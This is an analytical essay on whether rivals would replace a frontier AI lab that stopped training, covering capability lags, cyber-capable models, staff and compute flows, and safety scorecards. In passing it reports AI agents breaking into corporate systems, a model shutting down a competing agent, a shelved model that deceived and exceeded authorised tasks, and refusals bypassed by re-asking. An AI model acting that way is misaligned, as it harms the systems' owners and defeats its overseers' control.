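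P(L ≤ T) = Φ(ln(T ÷ 7) ÷ 0.4)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For six months, ln(6 ÷ 7) ÷ 0.4 is about −0.39, which gives a 35% chance. The chance is only 2% for three months, but 91% for a year and over 99% for two years. The same forecaster should therefore call replacement at the frontier very unlikely within three months and nearly certain within two years.

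The lab's exit can still delay later capabilities after rivals match its last model. If the lab would have kept improving and rivals continue at their old pace, they would reach each later capability one lag after the lab would have. Two years after the exit, rivals would be well past the lab's final model but still about seven months behind where the lab would have been.

### How far behind the followers are

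Most measurements of the lag compare closed models with open-weight ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

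Because benchmark scores are noisy, the researchers resampled them many times and recalculated the index each time. They used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average gap grew to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

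Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, plausibly because developers tune these models harder for public benchmarks. Leading labs also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the index misses. But private benchmarks can exaggerate the gap. To protect the questions, evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a poor setup can lower a model's score.

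Later estimates are in a similar range. In September 2026 Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

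When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, Raschka's gap was only 64 days. This gap is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well as Kimi, which was Fable 5.1. The replacement claim depends instead on how long after the release of the leader's model a rival first beats it. Since Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi's score, Kimi must have beaten the previous version, Fable 5, which came out 148 days before Kimi. The wait for an open-weight model better than Fable 5 could therefore have been as long as 148 days, more than twice the published gap.

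The choice of benchmarks can make as much difference. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, 130 days after the preview of o1, and Raschka counts that as the lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used other benchmarks and found that R1 still fell 12 points short. On those benchmarks, open models took 8.5 months to close the gap, with an updated R1 in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later held a lead for 4.8 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held one for six months. The paper concludes that the gap reopens with each new kind of model and then closes faster than before, but this is based on only three cycles. The researchers also still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

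### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic came close to testing the replacement claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. It said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", potentially beyond developers committed to deploying them safely.

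Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers through its programming interface, and some commentators argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to several benchmarks that were too easy to separate the two. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval three to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five).

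The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked the models in the same order. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI notes that earlier models were already good at this, and that the partners' many discoveries may partly reflect how much more they were spending on the search.

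OpenAI thus took just 16 days to offer part of what Anthropic had withheld. It is very unlikely that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, because training a frontier model takes months. OpenAI would have released GPT-5.5 at about the same time regardless of what Anthropic did. This supports the replacement claim for two labs with nearly equal capabilities.

The test ended after only nine weeks, when Anthropic itself put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. According to mythos.one, a website about these models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model, remained restricted. Anthropic had kept training throughout and had told its rivals what was possible, so we can't tell from this episode how long they would have needed if Anthropic had stopped training.

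Open-weight models took longer to approach Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

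Other tests of GLM-5.2 gave conflicting results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest of them. The Graphistry and Semgrep evaluations covered investigating attacks and finding flaws. If older models were already good at finding flaws, such tests would show a smaller gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading models than tests of complete attacks would.

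In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability in a joint British and American test that AISI announced in July, so its release did not disprove Amodei's estimate.

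Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it completed safety work. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. At best, then, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview after half a year.

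OpenAI controls access to GPT-5.5, so it can monitor users and ban them. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this for copies that others run, and AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A model can also do damage without matching the frontier. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

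### What followers owe to the leader

All of these lags occurred while the leader was still developing and selling its models. Its rivals knew that a capability was possible, had some idea how to build it and could often buy access to the finished product. If the leader disappears, another developer has to reach new capabilities first, which may take longer than following did.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways followers benefit from a leader's work. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and they reconstruct the leader's methods from public information. A breakthrough may also persuade other labs that the goal is worth a large investment. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some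 of them trained with several times less computing power.

Followers can also train on a leading model's outputs, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. It tentatively guesses that distillation helps a follower as much as having several times the computing power would, but not ten times. Graphistry's researchers suggested, without proof, that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter Interconnects judged that distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3 and credited Moonshot with scaling up known methods. Moonshot still benefited from others having shown that those methods work.

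DeepSeek's 130 days therefore measure how fast it could follow o1, not when it would have built a reasoning model if OpenAI had never released one. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major lab was publishing research on having models do more computation while answering. Someone else would probably have built a reasoning model, but perhaps later, because no lab had yet shown how well the approach worked.

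The history of invention partly supports this view. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once the knowledge it builds on exists. But a list of duplicates can't show how many discoveries were made only once, and the second discovery sometimes comes much later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other scientists rediscovered them only around 1900. AI development seems closer to the case of calculus, since several rich companies are pursuing the same goals with similar methods.

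Nobody knows how much the leader's absence would lengthen the lag. If it doubled the median in the earlier example from seven months to 14, the chance of a match within a year would fall from 91% to 35%, but the chance within two years would fall only from over 99% to 91%. Followers' dependence on the leader could therefore greatly change a forecast with a short deadline but would have little effect on the two-year question about Anthropic. That question also assumes that Anthropic keeps selling its existing models, so rivals could still study those and would lose only its demonstrations of new capabilities.

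### Leaders, near-equals and followers

How long replacement takes depends on the lab's position when it leaves. If it is the clear leader, the frontier falls back by the closest rival's full lag, plus any time rivals lose because they no longer have a leader to follow.

When one of several nearly equal labs leaves, the capabilities of the best remaining models may be no lower. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on Epoch AI's general index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 two weeks later. Removing Anthropic's public models would not have changed the highest score on any day from February to April. Any developers training their models on the outputs of stronger ones would also have had other leading models to learn from.

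A follower's exit delays the frontier even less, because its rivals can already do everything it can. The leaders would lose only the ideas they might have borrowed from it. Epoch AI points out that leaders and followers borrow from each other, especially when the follower publishes its weights.

A lab's lead can vary by field. In April 2026 Anthropic was one of several near-equals in general capability but was months ahead in exploiting software flaws. A forecaster who used the general index would have expected rivals to match Mythos Preview almost immediately. Public scores also may not reflect a lab's current position, because developers finish models long before they release them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. A rival's unreleased model may therefore already match the apparent leader's.

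## Where its staff, computing power and funding would go

When a lab closes, it frees the chips that rivals need to serve its former customers and the researchers they need to continue its frontier work. Staff would choose their next employers, but data centre owners would decide who rents the computing power next, so a forecaster should estimate separately where each would go.

### Five destinations for staff

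Suppose a lab with 1,000 technical staff closes. In the table, they go to five destinations, and the numbers are invented. "Work per person" is how much frontier research a destination gains from each person who arrives, where 1 is the amount that person did at the old lab. "Risk per unit" is how dangerous each unit of that research is, where 1 is the old lab's level.

| Destination | People | Work per person | Risk per unit | Effect on r and k |
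|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful labs | 450 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Adds to r, raises k |
| Equally careful labs | 250 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Adds to r, pulls k towards 1 |
| New firms | 100 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Adds less to r; k depends on the founders |
| Safety work outside labs | 100 | 0 | none | Adds nothing to r; may lower k if successors use the research |
| Leaving the field | 100 | 0 | none | Adds nothing to r |

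The replacement share for research is then

r = (450 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.68

and the risk ratio is the average risk of that work:

k = (405 × 1.5 + 225 × 1.0 + 50 × 1.2) ÷ 680 ≈ 1.31

If 100 of the people going to less careful labs went into outside safety work instead, r would fall to 0.59 and k would be almost unchanged at 1.28. If those 100 people went to equally careful labs instead, r would stay at 0.68, but k would fall just below 1.25, the threshold for "worse" in the forecasting question about Anthropic.

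The 0.9 figure assumes that the new employers hire these people in addition to everyone they would have hired anyway. If a rival has a fixed number of jobs, each arrival displaces another candidate, and the rival gains only the difference in ability between the two. A lab that stops frontier training but stays open, as in the forecasting question, would also keep some of its researchers, which lowers r further.

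### What ordinary job moves show

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore joined another large AI developer.

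These percentages describe people leaving DeepMind, who most often go to Anthropic, the lab whose absence is in question. Anthropic loses few people. In 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. That ratio is high partly because Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022.

Retention figures are a better measure of loyalty, but they are older. They come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used a database of more than 650 million professionals. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic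 for OpenAI. SignalFire's researchers expected some of this shift because Anthropic was the fashionable new company. The firm's June 2026 edition has no newer retention figures for individual labs, so the 80% figure covers people who joined before most of Anthropic's present staff.

Both datasets have gaps. Zeki leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, and it may miss people who share little about themselves publicly. SignalFire relies at least partly on LinkedIn, which does not list Meta's AI researchers separately from the rest of Meta, so SignalFire (2026) left them out of its comparison of frontier labs. Neither dataset shows how many people changed jobs because of safety.

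Even perfect data on ordinary job changes might not predict what staff would do after a shutdown, because a closure also forces out people who had turned down every rival. Top researchers want money, computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Other large labs can offer most of that. But if a lab closes because its leaders think the work is too dangerous, employees who agree have a reason not to do the same work elsewhere.

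Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of its employees would agree. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. But Anthropic's stock market listing in November made many employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, so they can now afford to refuse a rival's offer. Others could return to companies outside frontier AI. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer lists the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks among the main places Anthropic hires from.

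### When a workforce moves together

The best evidence that a lab's staff might move together comes from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Over the weekend, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new AI research group of their own. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff of jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

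The letter also accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". If that is accurate, some directors were willing to consider something like a principled shutdown. Over 90% of the workforce was ready to carry on at a larger company that already had the chips, so after a shutdown r for research could have come close to 1 within months.

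Still, signing a letter commits people to little, and nobody actually moved. Employees wanted their chief executive back, and the crisis threatened a share sale that would have made many of them rich. If Anthropic's own leaders decided to close it, staff would have no popular boss to follow to a rival. I would treat the OpenAI case as close to an upper limit on how many staff would move to a rival, because employees opposed the decision and a rich company offered to take them all.

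Smaller groups move together more often. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, took about 20 of its employees to her start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

Some of the people who join new firms soon return to large ones. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, citing a count by Business Insider, reports that 13 of the 42 original team members at Thinking Machines had left after little more than a year, and that Meta had hired seven people from the company. Many left soon after their first shares vested and became theirs to keep. By August 2026 a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, had left, reportedly to work at OpenAI on AI systems that help build their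 successors. A forecaster looking two years ahead should therefore move some people from the "new firms" row of the table to one of the two rows for established labs.

### Resigning one at a time

In autumn 2026 several people left frontier labs to stop doing the work. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and decided to leave the industry, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there vested.

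David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson wrote in an essay for The Atlantic of joining "a parade of former colleagues", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so Benton belongs in the table's row for safety work outside labs.

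Others shared these fears but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Olson, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*). One possible explanation, from *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), is that many safety researchers feel that if their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". Belief in the replacement claim can help to make it true, because after a closure, a researcher who believed it would have a reason to join another frontier lab and try to make that one safer.

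Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects that reasoning. In an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. He offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, as an alternative place to work.

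Neither the resignations nor Bengio's letter has come close to the 700 signatures of 2023, partly because OpenAI's staff had less to give up. By moving together, they could have kept their colleagues, their work and probably much of their income, while Coxon gave up unvested shares and a career. A closure would end the old jobs anyway, so more people might choose safety work than the resignations suggest, but only if somebody had the money to employ them. A closing lab with cash left could provide some of that money by paying its researchers to work on safety for a year or two.

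### What breaking up a team costs

Former colleagues may achieve less if they scatter than they did together. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied how coauthors fared after 112 leading life scientists died suddenly while still active. Sudden deaths make a good test because the collaborators neither chose the separation nor expected it. The researchers followed 5,267 star-coauthor pairs at American medical schools and compared the coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. After a star's death, coauthors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but no steeper when the star had strong connections to the main public funder. The researchers concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than of influence.

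A bankruptcy is closer to the closure of a lab, since it can break up many teams at once. In *Teams and Bankruptcy* (2024), Baghai, Silva and Ye used patents from 1980 to 2015 to compare American inventors whose employers went bankrupt with inventors whose employers would go bankrupt later. Productivity was on average 3 to 4% lower in the ten years after a bankruptcy than in the ten years before, with the largest fall in the first three years. Inventors who had always patented with colleagues fared worse than those who never had. Their patent count fell by a further 6% and their citations per patent by a further 10%, and two years after the bankruptcy they were 12 percentage points less likely to be patenting at all.

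Moving together seems to prevent much of the damage. *Bankruptcy and teams* (2019), an Oxford Law Blogs summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that inventors who ended up at the same company as former teammates produced more than before the bankruptcy. It cautions that the more successful teams may be the ones that survive. Teams also fared better if an industrial company bought their employer, and worse in states that enforce non-compete agreements, which restrict people from joining a competitor. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally does not enforce them.

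These effects are small enough to make 0.9 a reasonable guess for work per person at an established lab. It could still be too high, because a frontier lab's researchers depend on code, internal tools and unreleased models that belong to the company. A scientist whose coauthor dies still has the same laboratory, whereas an Anthropic researcher who joined Meta would have to start again with Meta's tools, unless Meta had bought Anthropic's.

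### One employee and a whole lab

An employee who says "If I quit, they will just hire someone else" is often right, because the job, the budget and the chips remain, and the company looks for someone to fill the job. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a lab closes, because its jobs disappear and its researchers look for work elsewhere. Other organizations replace the lab's research only if they create new jobs or fill ones that would have stayed empty.

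If a researcher quits and the next-best applicant would do 95% as much, the company loses 5% of one person's work. But if 1,000 researchers left the field together, their employers could not find 1,000 applicants that good, because all the frontier labs recruit from the same small pool. Zeki counted only 20,900 people in such jobs at 10 companies, so 1,000 would be about 5% of them.

The effect of Bengio's appeal depends on how many people follow it. If ten do, their employers will probably fill the jobs within months, perhaps with people who care less about safety, but if a thousand do, frontier research could slow. Even a single resignation can have effects beyond the lost work. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people.

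### Computing power

Researchers can't do much frontier work without chips, and extra chips are less useful without researchers. As a simple model, suppose research output is the square root of staff times chips. Rivals together have 100 units of each and produce 100 units of research. The lab has 30 of each and produces 30. If the lab closes and all its staff join the rivals, but none of its chips do, the rivals produce

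√(130 × 100) ≈ 114

They gain 14 of the 30 lost units, so r is 0.47. If they also get the chips, they produce 130 units and r is 1. The relationship between staff, chips and research is surely more complicated than this, but a forecaster who looked only at where the staff went could badly overestimate r.

The chips would probably not stay idle for long. An idle data centre still costs its owner money, so the owner would lower the rent until someone leased it. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in March 2025 that Google and Meta were taking over data-centre capacity that Microsoft had given up. Anthropic's replacements might need time to adapt their software, because Anthropic uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

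Future capacity is different, because lower rents would also lead builders to cancel projects. For a given fall in rent, let D be the extra capacity that other customers take and S the capacity that builders cancel. Together these have to equal the capacity the lab gave up, so

r = D ÷ (D + S)

If a 1% fall in rent leads other customers to take three more units and builders to cancel one, r is 0.75. For chips that already exist, S is close to zero and r is close to 1. Over several years, S grows and r falls. r includes every kind of customer, even a bank or drug company that rents the chips for something unrelated to frontier AI.

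In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Some of the hardware this money would buy probably does not exist yet.

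A single AI developer would probably struggle to take on all of this on top of its own plans. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are better placed, because they own much of the hardware that Anthropic rents and could use it for their own models or rent it to others. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's xAI would be obvious candidates to rent it. Whether they could pay would depend partly on winning Anthropic's customers, whose spending was supposed to cover these bills. Demand is strong, so other companies would probably put the existing chips to use quickly. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, and suppliers can charge high prices for those only when capacity is scarce.

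Anthropic could keep some chips for safety research or negotiate over who takes the rest. But it could not afford to leave hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity unused, and once a contract ended, the owner could rent to the highest bidder, which could easily be a less careful lab. So for existing computing power, I expect r to be close to 1 within a year of a complete closure, and k to be at least as high as it is for staff. If Anthropic stopped training but kept selling its models, it would release its chips more slowly, as its customers left.

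### Funding

Capital moves even more easily than chips, but it need not go to another AI company. Investors who sold their shares in a closing lab could buy Google shares, government bonds or property. The lab's exit would give its rivals more customers and higher expected profits, which should attract investors unless the exit made them warier of AI.

More money would increase rivals' research only if they were short of money. A company that can already raise all the money it wants but cannot get enough chips or electricity would gain little from extra investors. A start-up founded by the lab's former staff could gain a great deal. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Nolan.

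Safety organisations outside the labs have far less money than the labs do. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October 2026, and that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. The $200 million is about 0.02% of Anthropic's disclosed commitments. With that money, LawZero could hire some of Anthropic's researchers but take over almost none of its computing power.

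## Whether the successors are less careful

Even if a rival takes over a closed lab's customers, researchers and chips, the replacement claim is true only if the rival is more dangerous with them than the lab was. The risk ratio k captures this difference, but nobody can measure it directly, so forecasters have to infer it from developers' promises, outside grades, past incidents, withheld models and independent reviews. Each kind of evidence can mislead, usually because careful developers disclose more.

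### Two scorecards

Developers' written safety commitments are the easiest thing to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

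The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. xAI committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, written before the company dropped its general promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

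For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators cover safety benchmarks, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, as well as policies. Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, each expert covering the domains they knew best. FLI averaged the grades within each domain, then across domains. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F zero. The ranks for the previous edition come from Fortune (2025).

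| Developer | FLI grade, July 2026 | FLI score | FLI grade, December 2025 | FLI rank, old and new | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | 1, 1 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | 2, 2 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 3, 3 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | 6, 4 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | 5, 5 | no policy |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | 8, 6 | no policy |
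| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 4, 7 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | 7, 8 | no policy |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | none, 9 | no policy |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind. They differ on how far back Google DeepMind is, and SaferAI ranks it just below Meta. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's written policy is more explicit about how disasters might happen, while the other scorecards also count things like safety research. So the choice of what to count can reverse the order of two large successors.

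The lower ranks are also unstable. xAI dropped three places in seven months, and Meta rose two. Some of this may reflect differences in disclosure. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return FLI's survey, and FLI concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is somewhat persuasive against the transparency grades, but less so against FLI's complaint that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI.

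The three leaders got similar grades in existential safety, the domain most relevant to catastrophe, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and everyone else got an F. FLI also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

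### Incidents and releases in 2026

FLI's four highest-ranked companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, did not have the fewest serious incidents, so the ranking does not seem to measure danger well. Their AI agents broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

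This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it looks. The same companies have some of the most capable agents and many of the users, so even a low failure rate per task would produce many incidents. They also investigate and publish more. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 had shut down a competing agent. A developer that never ran such an experiment would have had no bad result to publish. A fair comparison of incidents would need each company's failure rate per task and some idea of how hard it looked for failures, and nobody outside the companies has both.

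Decisions about releases are better evidence, because holding back a finished model costs money. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

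The decision reflects well on OpenAI's willingness to act on its tests and badly on the training that produced the model. The number of models a company shelves depends on how many bad ones it makes, how often it detects them, and how often it then holds them back. A company that made the same model but did not test it would have released it, and its record would have looked better until something went wrong.

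Anthropic's closest equivalent was its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic also both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. On conduct alone, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI is much more reckless than Anthropic. Further down the ranking, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work despite its D-.

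The case for a larger gap rests on the companies' internal cultures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, writes that Anthropic's technical staff show a much greater sense of responsibility than people at other labs, and that OpenAI's cultural problems are deeper. He cites David Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. He also considers Anthropic's culture inadequate. These are impressions from conversations and from people who left, but culture may matter more than anything FLI can grade, as FLI acknowledges.

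### What independent reviewers found

Independent reviewers can see material that the scorecards miss. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the models probably could not do much covertly, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

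METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

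If Anthropic's models are fairly safe because they can't yet do enough damage, a careless rival's models of similar ability are fairly safe for the same reason, at least with respect to misalignment. k would then be close to 1 today, and might be below 1 for a successor several months behind the frontier. Safeguards matter more as models become more capable, so the difference in risk between the same two companies could be much larger by the end of 2028. The forecasting question is about that later date, for which nobody has tested either company's safeguards.

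METR has criticised other parts of Anthropic's case too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed low risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

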